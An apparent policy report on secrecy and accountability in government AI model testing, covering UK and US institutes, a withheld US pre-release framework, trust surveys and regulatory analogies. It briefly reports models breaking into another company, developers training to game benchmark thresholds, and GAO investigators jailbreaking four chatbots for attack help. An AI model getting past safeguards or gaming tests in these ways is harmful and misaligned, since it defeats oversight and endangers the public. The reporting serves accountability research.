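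The names of models under test are evidently not always too sensitive to publish. There may be good reasons for naming some models and not others, such as whether the developer had agreed or had already announced the model. But the government has not set out a rule, so the public can't tell whether it names models on a consistent principle or only when the results are good.

Most news of lost access has come from the press. In September, a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Ministers never publicly confirmed a wider loss of access.

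Parliament has also had to press for information. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to ask for an urgent meeting. It had first asked in July, almost two months earlier, and the institute had confirmed it only that week. The letter ITPro quotes, in which de Zoete discussed access to GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1, went to this committee's chair. It contained the kind of information that ministers had earlier declined to give about other models, but not the test results.

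### The EU and American records

It is unclear whether the EU AI Office has published an evaluation of any named model since it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The AI Act lets the office evaluate a model but does not require it to publish the result. The Network's third joint exercise, to which the office contributed, named no models and took place before the office had these powers. The office has also had only a few months to request documents, find them inadequate, run an evaluation and hear the developer's reply. The lack of a well-known result so far is therefore weak evidence of how open the office will be.

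NIST announced in May 2026 that US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Apart from the two joint reports of late 2024, the centre's best-known published evaluations concern Chinese models. The total shows how active the centre is, but not how many evaluations found a serious problem or how many could safely be published.

### What institutes share with one another

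Institutes can give each other information that they withhold from the public. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together and share information about models' risks. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* confirms that British findings also go to national security partners and international counterparts, but does not specify which findings or counterparts.

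Thurnherr proposes a procedure for deciding what the two institutes should share with the whole Network. Officials first identify information that would be useful to share, then ask whether it could contain sensitive or proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they share it. If either is yes, they withhold it from the Network for now but may share it with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they decide case by case.

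| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the Network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Detailed evaluation methods | Results of pre-release tests, before the model's release |
| Evaluation software, such as Inspect | Results of pre-release tests, after the model's release | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Results of tests on released models | Model weights and other proprietary information |
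| Lessons about running an institute | Preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Sharing can help institutes with limited staff avoid duplicating work, and it means developers face fewer conflicting demands. Thurnherr also thinks that openness would build trust in the British and American institutes, which have better access to developers than most. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and expects it to change if, for example, institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information.

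The proposal was not official policy, but the Network's public work fits it fairly well. Members have shared software, written guidance together and run joint tests, mostly on public benchmarks and open-weight models. These activities help institutes agree on a common method, but mutual recognition would require more. A foreign government that relies on a British test to decide how to respond to a new model needs the result before the model's release, when Thurnherr would withhold it from the Network. Sharing the result with one trusted ally would solve the problem only for that ally, and the other members would still have to run their own tests or wait.

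### Why secret tests are hard to repeat

UK AISI's chemistry and biology tests each contain more than 280 private questions. Human experts averaged 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, so the institute reports models' scores relative to the experts'. Another institute could not use those baselines with its own questions, because experts might find its questions easier or harder. It would have to write a new test and recruit new experts. If its conclusion differed from the British one, neither institute could find out why without showing the other its questions.

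Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and makes the same mistakes. Tests built independently are less likely to share a fault, but institutes can benefit from this only if they later compare results and investigate the differences.

When institutes withhold some results, the published ones may also be unrepresentative. Suppose two institutes test the same 40 models and disagree seriously about ten of them. If they publish only results for ten models they agree on, outsiders will see perfect agreement and may conclude that the methods need no further standardisation. There is no evidence that any institute selects its results in this way, but outsiders could not tell from the public record if one did.

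Outsiders also cannot measure how much governments withhold by counting reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. Totals such as "more than 30 models" and "more than 40 evaluations" don't help much, since one evaluation could be a few days of automated tests and another several weeks of expert red teaming. A published report on a model may also leave out whole areas of testing. If AISI publishes a model's cyber results but nothing on biology, it may have found nothing of concern in biology, found something too dangerous to describe, or not tested it.

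## The United States in 2026: halted reports and an unpublished testing framework

During 2026 the US government gave its security agencies a larger role in testing AI models, and the public learned less about the tests. An executive order, court papers and press reports document the change, though some of the most important claims come from anonymous officials.

### The order of 2 June

US CAISI was still publicising its work on 5 May, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The notice described the centre as industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI. NIST quoted Chris Fall, the centre's director at the time, saying that the agreements would help "scale our work in the public interest". White House officials later told the centre to take the notice down while they finished an executive order, according to unnamed people cited in *White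 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

The White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump signed the final version on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

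- A classified benchmarking process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.
- A voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners.

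Trusted partners are organisations that get a powerful model early, partly so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use the order to challenge the NSA director's decision.

The order does not mention US CAISI or require it to stop publishing. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks.

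That instruction reportedly came separately. The Wall Street Journal reported the week after the signing that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. In the White House's quoted reply, a spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but said that the entire administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

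The halt seems to have been incomplete, since the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, the assessment of Kimi K3 later that summer. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or the instruction may have taken full effect only later. By November the Associated Press was reporting, in the story on ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad if "research" includes work on methods, because the centre opened a consultation on its draft uplift guide the same month. The best reading of the evidence is that the centre kept publishing advice on how to test models but stopped publishing the results of its own tests.

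### A framework for the companies that take part

On 4 August, White House staff met AI companies to go over the new framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the government did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. The order required the government to write a framework but did not require its release.

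*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies at the meeting. Uninvited companies, outside researchers and allied governments did not know what the framework contained, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The framework may influence whether UK AISI sees an American model before release.

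Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not determine whether the government's reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment, or something else. The White House declined to comment to Axios.

Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped, according to the AP story. Senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex. This format would have let the administration explain its policy publicly while limiting sensitive details to people with clearance. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

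### The lawsuit and the 30 records

Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, requested the framework and related records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the group asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided.

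Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight. The claim about releases goes further than the text of the order, which makes review voluntary. But the government had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June by means other than the order, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to decline a review. The claim about customers has better support, because government records show that it told AI companies which partners it had cleared.

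In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four subjects: the text of the framework, the terms for joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The June order had required the Treasury to form such a clearinghouse, where government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The government still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

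The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Its refusal letter of 30 October came with a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. The fullest account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
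|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government invokes Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and says in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". American courts usually defer to the executive on such predictions, so this may be the government's strongest ground for withholding the document. But only people with clearance may see classified information, and the government discussed the framework with a range of companies on 4 August. Either their staff had clearance, they saw a different version, or some of the content was not classified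 at the time. The government could say which explanation is correct without revealing anything in the document.

Under Exemption 3, the government relies on another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats by exempting what they share from public-records requests. It could plausibly protect details of an attack a company reported. It less obviously covers the framework, which tells companies how the government's own process works, unless the framework includes threat information from companies.

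According to the index, Exemption 4, which covers commercial information, applies because the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that AI companies gave the cyber director's office for national security purposes. Customer lists are a standard example of a trade secret, so this is a good reason to withhold the names, but a weaker reason to withhold every word of 28 messages, some of which may describe conditions the government attached to its approval.

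The government invokes Exemption 5, which covers internal communications, to protect advice to the president, deliberations before a decision and lawyers' advice. The exemption fits the draft order, which includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, so disclosing the draft's basic wording would probably do little harm. Disclosing the legal discussion could do more harm, because officials are less likely to ask lawyers frank questions if the answers will be published.

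The same exemption is harder to apply to the framework. If the 31 July document was final, it records a decision rather than the deliberations before it. If the government also gave it to companies, it was no longer purely internal. But Forlini described the version at the August meeting as a draft, and the index does not show whether the two documents are the same.

FOIA normally requires an agency to release the parts of a record that no exemption covers. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to state how much of any mixed document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. The government replied that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. The index lists no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which could mean that no such document exists or that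 the search missed it.

### New reporting lines and a company accord

In November the AP reported that White House officials had recently asked the American centre to report informally to one of their offices. The AP's sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The head of NIST was temporarily running the centre, because its director had been hired and dismissed within days in April and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

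Critics told the AP they feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are predictions, and the AP gives no example of a changed finding. Publishing assessments gives a centre some protection from political pressure, because outsiders would notice if a later statement contradicted an earlier one. Without publication, outsiders would have to rely on staff to speak up.

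By then the centre was called CAISSI, but readers can infer little about its role from the new name. In late September Trump ordered departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order defined the new term to mean the same technologies. The White House also set up a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to recommend policy on subjects including standards and how companies report breaches.

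The administration has meanwhile asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A Reuters story, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, gives the dates that officials and the companies set on 3 December:

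- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for detecting models that access computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

An auditor with good access could find problems that a government test would miss, since it could watch a company's systems for months rather than only the 30 days before a release. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the published milestones do not include releasing the audit reports. At the time of the AP's story, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The accord could therefore make models safer without giving the public any more evidence than before.

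Cairncross has since left his post. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, will succeed him, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Democrats will then run the committees that can demand documents and call officials to testify. That may be a faster way to get the framework than the lawsuit, particularly if members with clearance are willing to read it in private.

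### The case for secrecy

In its letter, the government gives legal grounds for withholding the records but does not explain in detail what harm releasing them would cause. The order and the nature of the tests suggest a fuller defence that should be taken seriously.

The benchmarks measure whether a model can carry out advanced cyber-attacks. To write hard, realistic tasks, the NSA may draw on its knowledge of foreign hackers, its own techniques, or unfixed software flaws. Publishing the tasks could expose this information. A published threshold could also help a developer train a model to score just below it and avoid designation.

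Secrecy about the partners also has a practical purpose. Thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to steal it. The list would also show which banks or utilities did not yet have the model to help repair their systems. The order provides for suitable nondisclosure terms for developers, which may make them more willing to hand over unreleased models.

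These concerns became more than theoretical in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. A government that learned of such abilities before a model's release would have good reason to warn defenders first and the public afterwards.

The administration could add that a pause in publication is normal when responsibility moves between agencies, since two bodies might otherwise issue conflicting assessments of the same model. It can also say that it isn't imposing secret law on anyone, because the framework is voluntary.

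### How far the security argument reaches

This defence is much stronger for some of the withheld information than for the rest. The government has not published its criteria for testing models, the names of participants, the results or the decisions that follow.

The criteria include both the test and the rules around it. Security is a convincing reason to withhold the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it has no such requirement for the framework, which covers procedures including how a developer applies, how long the government keeps a model and who may handle it. UK AISI has published comparable information about its own procedures, including how long each tier of testing takes. The seven pages may mix procedure and sensitive detail too thoroughly to separate, but that would be unusual for a document meant to tell companies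 how to take part.

Participation also covers two groups, the developers and the trusted partners. The developers' identities are hardly secret, since NIST named three of them in May and Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The case for keeping the trusted partners' identities confidential is much stronger. Even so, the government could state how many there are, which sectors they come from, how it chooses them and whether any are foreign, without naming them. Those details would be of some use to a competitor that suspected favouritism, while telling a hacker very little.

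The four subjects in the narrowed request did not include evaluation results, so the 30 records do not show how the government would defend withholding results. The security argument for withholding them depends on timing. A report that an unreleased model can break into a common type of server should wait until the servers' owners have fixed the flaw. The argument is weak for overall scores on models already in use. The centre's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, published after the June order, gave cyber scores for that model, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the government evidently did not think those scores would cause grave damage.

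The decisions matter most for accountability, because the government would have to justify them. They include whether a model is covered, which partners may have it, and what officials do if they think a release is unsafe. Briefly delaying the announcement of a decision might protect a partner or allow time for repairs. It is hard to see a security reason for never disclosing how many models the government has designated, or how often it has asked a developer to wait.

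Officials were apparently approving trusted partners before they had finished writing the rules. The first message in the index clearing partners is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners on 26 June, so the earliest messages may concern that model, though the index does not confirm this. Officials may have had sensible interim rules, or they may have decided case by case under pressure. Outsiders cannot tell which, but an inspector with access to the messages could.

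The government's only record on the legal basis is a draft order that it considers privileged. It may be entitled to withhold its lawyers' advice, but it could still tell the public which law it relies on. FOIA does not require it to do so, because the Act gives access only to existing records. Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would therefore leave some of its questions unanswered.

None of this shows that the American tests are poor. The NSA may have better tasks and more skilled evaluators than US CAISI ever had, and the framework may be fair to every company that uses it. The evidence also doesn't show whether the motive was security or politics, since either could have led officials to withhold the same 60 pages.

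The case is an even weaker guide to other countries. UK AISI lost some access to American models in the same year but kept naming models and publishing results, even though it depends on voluntary cooperation and works closely with security officials. That is reason to doubt that voluntary access or national-security work must lead to as much secrecy as in Washington. The EU AI Office has different legal duties and too short a record for a useful comparison. An American ruling on the exemptions would not bind either body.

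## Evidence on secrecy and trust from surveys and other inspection regimes

The American government kept its testing framework secret on security grounds, and this secrecy might reduce public trust. Opinion surveys and experiments on openness give some idea of how much it could do so. Banking, nuclear power and car manufacturing are also useful comparisons, because outside inspectors have worked in each for decades under very different rules on publication.

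### What people want from AI testing

Americans are more likely to want independent experts to test AI than to want the government to do it. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a nationally representative survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. The fieldwork ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026). Asked who should run safety tests on AI systems before release, 72% of adults chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since the figures add up to more than 100%. At least 20% must have chosen both experts and the government, so the result does not show that the public rejects government testing.

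American voters in June preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, according to the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, found that 89% supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". The question did not mention drawbacks, such as helping attackers or giving developers something to train on, so support might fall if people had to weigh them. It also concerned companies' results rather than a government's.

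Americans have much less confidence in their government's handling of AI. CBS News (2026) and the pollster YouGov asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 May whether US government policy "will, or will not, make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". Two-thirds said that it probably or certainly would not. 52% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats thought it would, so the answers may partly reflect people's opinion of the party in power. The question did not mention testing.

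Small changes in the question can also reverse the order of the answers. Fathom (2025), another advocacy group, asked 2,036 Americans in August and September 2025 whom they trusted to govern AI. Independent experts again came first, with 56%, but technology companies (50%) ranked above the federal government (35%), the reverse of their order in Gallup's survey. People may trust a company to help write the rules without wanting it to test its own product.

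The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organisations, commissioned a survey of 3,513 UK residents. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the survey took place in November 2024 and focused on specific uses of AI in areas such as policing and health care, so it shows little about attitudes to tests for weapons or hacking skills. In a later Ada Lovelace poll, reported in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. UK AISI is a different kind of body, so this is weak evidence of support for it.

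### Whether publication raises trust

People who want to see test results may not trust the tester more after reading them. To measure how publication affects trust, researchers have to compare people who saw the results with similar people who did not.

Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies of whether government openness increases trust, and excluded 19 because they had asked the same people both how open the government was and how much they trusted it. An optimist may answer both questions favourably, which makes openness appear to produce trust. About 90% of the excluded studies had found a positive effect and none a negative one. Of the remaining 27, ten found a positive effect, eight a mixed one, six a negative one and three none. Keeping the 19 studies would have raised the share of positive findings from 37% to nearly 60%.

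The experiments in the review show how much depends on what people read:

| Country | What participants saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A regulator's enforcement decisions | Rose |
| Netherlands | Transcripts of a local council's debates | Fell |
| Sweden | How officials set priorities in public health care | Fell |
| Sweden | How officials made decisions on leisure and road safety | No significant change |
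| South Korea | Results of a policy against identity theft | Fell if the results were bad; no significant change if they were good |
| Ireland | Detailed results of the government's pandemic response | Rose among people who already trusted the government; fell among those who did not |

The Dutch experiment on enforcement is the closest to AI testing, but a regulator that punishes a company takes visible action, whereas UK AISI usually only reports its findings. The Irish result is less encouraging for the American centre, because if Democrats and Republicans start with different levels of trust, publishing more about government testing could widen the gap.

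*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 436 results from 49 studies and found that transparency had a small positive average effect on trust, of 0.13. The effect was weaker when the information concerned how a government makes decisions. Many of the individual results could still be negative, and the true average may be lower if the analysis includes surveys with the flaw that Ripamonti identified.

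Knowing that they have a right to see government information does not seem to increase people's trust in government. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) told some American adults about the Freedom of Information Act or about open government data. This tended to make no difference to their trust in government agencies, or to lower it slightly.

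Partial disclosure may reduce trust. In *Transparency and Trust in Government*, an online experiment, a low level of transparency made a public body seem less competent to people who knew little about the subject. A high level made it seem more benevolent, but only to those inclined to distrust the government. *Transparency and trust* found in three experiments that openness did not raise trust and could lower it if people were disappointed by how little they got. An institute that publishes a few scores with no explanation could therefore lose some readers' trust.

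A fall in trust is not always bad. If an institute publishes a weak evaluation and readers trust the institute less, they have judged it correctly. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on trust, so publication could improve accountability while leaving trust unchanged. None of these experiments used a report on an AI model, and an experiment that shows people a single message can't measure how trust would change over years of regular publication.

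### Bank stress tests

American bank supervisors keep some of their findings secret and publish others. They continually examine large banks, score each from 1 to 5 and keep the scores confidential. Since the financial crisis they have also run stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In the 2013 scenario, unemployment rose to 12% and share prices fell by more than half. A bank fails the test if its capital, which absorbs losses, drops below a set share of its assets. The Federal Reserve publishes each bank's projected capital, income and losses by type of loan, while its staff analyse the detailed data that banks supply.

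*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) identifies two benefits of publication. It discourages recklessness, because investors can avoid risky banks or charge them more, and it lets outsiders judge the supervisors. Before the results of the first test, in 2009, supervisors explained what banks needed to pass and what would happen to those that failed. The second benefit applies directly to AI institutes, because a published result exposes the test to criticism even if it reveals nothing new about the model.

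Publication can also do harm, because it can stop banks from insuring one another against losses. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model in which a bank suffers extra damage if its assets are worth less than 1. Suppose three banks have assets worth 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7. They average 0.9, so if nobody knows which bank is which, pooling their risks can't protect them. If the regulator publishes every figure, only the first bank avoids the damage. But if it reveals only that the third bank is the weakest, the other two average exactly 1 and can both avoid the damage by pooling. If all three had averaged above 1, the regulator would have done best to publish nothing.

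This argument for vagueness does not apply to AI. Banks can share losses, but a hospital that uses a model with weak safeguards gains nothing from the strong safeguards on another company's model.

Some of Goldstein and Sapra's other warnings are more relevant to AI evaluations. Banks may choose loans that look good in the test, much as developers may train for a known benchmark, so Goldstein and Sapra advise against giving banks the full details of the regulator's model. Publishing a bad result can also start a run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. The remedy is to announce the corrective action with the result. The nearest equivalent for an AI institute is to wait to publish a jailbreak until the developer has blocked it.

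Goldstein and Sapra give little weight to the loss of trade secrets through disclosure, since a firm's rivals may gain what it loses. A bank regulator can take this view because banks, unlike the developers that UK AISI works with, cannot refuse to be tested.

Economists disagree about whether a regulator should publish results from an inaccurate test. Goldstein and Sapra recommend publishing a bank's result only when it is as precise and reliable as possible, because people may overreact to a wrong figure. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, presents a model in which disclosure is the better policy when the regulator's own measurements are relatively inaccurate. In the model, confidentiality encourages banks to speak frankly, but the regulator has to be lenient with them in return. One likely reason disclosure does better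 is that a regulator who can't easily catch a lie must offer more leniency to get the truth. AI evaluations are often inaccurate, so the choice depends on whether overreaction by readers or leniency towards developers is the greater danger. An institute that relies on voluntary access has good reason to worry about leniency.

The evidence from published tests is fairly favourable. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that before the 2009 bank stress test, investors had mostly guessed which banks were short of capital, but they learned from the results how large the shortfalls were. They conclude that the test helped calm the panic.

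Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, studied nine announcements up to 2015. They measured the size of share-price movements regardless of direction, since a 3% rise at one bank and a 3% fall at another would average to zero. Prices moved more than usual around most of the announcements, which suggests that investors learned something from them. They found little sign of the predicted harms. Financial analysts did not stop following the banks, their forecasts did not get worse, and banks did not lend less to one another. But most of the announcements came at a good time for banks, and two of the three authors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

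The Federal Reserve has since disclosed more than Goldstein and Sapra advised. In October 2025 it invited public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios (Federal Reserve Board, 2025). According to American Banker, critics feared that banks could use the details to "game the result". The Board still published the models alongside the final scenarios for 2026. One year of testing is too little to show whether the critics were right.

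Banks are easier to test in public than AI models. Accounting rules define capital, and the law requires large banks to take part in the tests. The Federal Reserve can restrict dividends at a bank that fails. In 2009, ten of the 19 banks tested were short of capital, and the US Treasury was ready to supply it to any that could not raise it privately. UK AISI and US CAISI have no agreed pass mark for a model and no power of their own to order a fix.

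### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps most of its inspection data confidential. Under a standard safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count, weigh and sample it to check that none has gone missing. The agency has to protect the commercial and industrial secrets its inspectors learn. Each year it publishes a statement of its overall conclusions and sends a fuller report to its Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the United Nations Security Council. The board can question the inspectors and act on what they find, but it represents governments, and most of the public never sees the evidence.

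The published conclusions also depend on how much the inspectors could see. Some countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency may conclude that all nuclear material in these countries remained in peaceful use, but for countries with only the standard agreement, it limits its conclusion to declared material. The distinction matters because Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors were routinely checking its declared material. An AI institute could likewise limit its published conclusion to the version of the model it was given, without revealing any of its prompts.

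Nuclear material is much easier to measure than an AI model's capabilities. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and two competent laboratories can expect to agree on the weight of a sample. Hacking skill has no comparable unit. Plutonium also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, which may not be true of an AI model, and a developer can replace a model within months. Nuclear inspectors work under binding agreements, whereas most AI institutes depend on companies' consent. The IAEA's experience shows that inspectors who work confidentially can still be accountable to an outside body, but not that an AI institute's findings would be reliable enough for such a body to act on.

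### Car crash tests

Crash-test programmes publish almost everything, including the test procedure and a rating for each car, but their procedures differ. In the American government's frontal test, the whole front of the car hits a rigid wall at 35 miles (56 kilometres) per hour. In a frontal test by Euro NCAP, the main European programme, the car and a moving barrier with a crushable face each travel at 50 kilometres per hour, and only half of the car's front hits the barrier. Euro NCAP also counts pedestrian protection towards its overall rating. Five stars in one programme therefore do not guarantee five in the other, but buyers can still use either programme to compare cars it has tested in the same way.

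A confidential inspector would have little left to check, because a rival laboratory can buy the same car and repeat the test. But publication lets manufacturers design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a frontal test that struck only the driver's side corner of the car. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned good ratings for protecting the driver. Only one would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger.

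Even so, the manufacturers had made the driver safer, while a developer that trains a model for a published test may gain only a better score. Publishing a pathogen test might help criminals, unlike publishing the speed of a crash barrier. AI institutes also have no record of harm comparable to the data on injuries in real accidents that researchers use to check crash ratings. A developer can change an AI model on its servers overnight, whereas cars of the same model are nearly identical when they leave the factory.

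The best comparison for an institute depends on the result it wants to publish. An overall score for a model already on sale is most like a car crash rating, because it reveals little that an attacker could use. A biological-weapons test on an unreleased model is closer to a nuclear inspection, where the details stay secret but another body can read them. Inspectors can work whether they publish results or keep the details secret, but these regimes don't establish how much secrecy an AI institute needs, because that depends on the hazards in its own tests and on its access to developers' models.

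## Ways to keep results confidential and still answer for them

An institute can keep the dangerous parts of a test secret without asking everyone to take the result on trust. It can publish the rest, show the secret parts to a smaller group, let an outsider judge what it removed, or use cryptography to prove certain facts about a record that few people may read. Each method leaves some mistakes or dishonesty that nobody outside the institute would catch.

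A hypothetical test helps show which ones. Suppose an institute wants to know whether an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, could attack a water company. It decides beforehand to warn ministers if the model takes control of simulated pumps in at least three of ten attempts. The model succeeds four times, using an unfixed flaw in a real remote-access program. But three of those attempts also relied on an administrator password that a technician had left on a test server. Without the password, the model might have succeeded only once, so the warning may be due to a fault in the test. The institute hasn't noticed the password. It has to keep the flaw secret until the program's maker fixes it, but somebody needs to be able to find the password.

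### Publishing everything except the dangerous details

The Canadian institute made the case for selective disclosure in July 2026, in the post on ISED's website. Selective disclosure means publishing an evaluation's purpose, method and limits while withholding details that could enable harm or spoil the test. Evaluators should publish at least five things:

- What the test is for, and which uses of the model it applies to.
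- What they measured and how.
- Which model or system they tested, and with what settings.
- The limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty.
- Any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer.

In the water company test, the public would learn that the model succeeded in four of ten attempts with its safeguards off, and that its true success rate could be from about 17% to 69%. They would also learn that the developer had provided the model voluntarily and could refuse to provide the next one.

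ISED's post would let evaluators withhold three kinds of material: datasets with hazardous content, attack methods they discovered during testing, and questions that could end up in a model's training data. For a hazardous dataset, they should still explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples. For ordinary questions, they can publish some and withhold the rest. A model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them in training. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, but it leaves the exact share open.

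Under these rules the institute would not name the remote-access program or print the model's commands. Readers could object that ten attempts are too few, but they couldn't find the password, because it appears only in the transcripts, which also contain the attack. They also couldn't tell whether the institute had withheld more than it needed to. The Canadian proposal calls on evaluators to decide carefully what to withhold but names nobody to review their decisions. It improves the evidence the public sees without giving anyone the right to question the institute or impose consequences.

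The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, selectively disclosed its findings in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). That spring, its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, asking two for help with a bomb attack and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four worked at first, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours.

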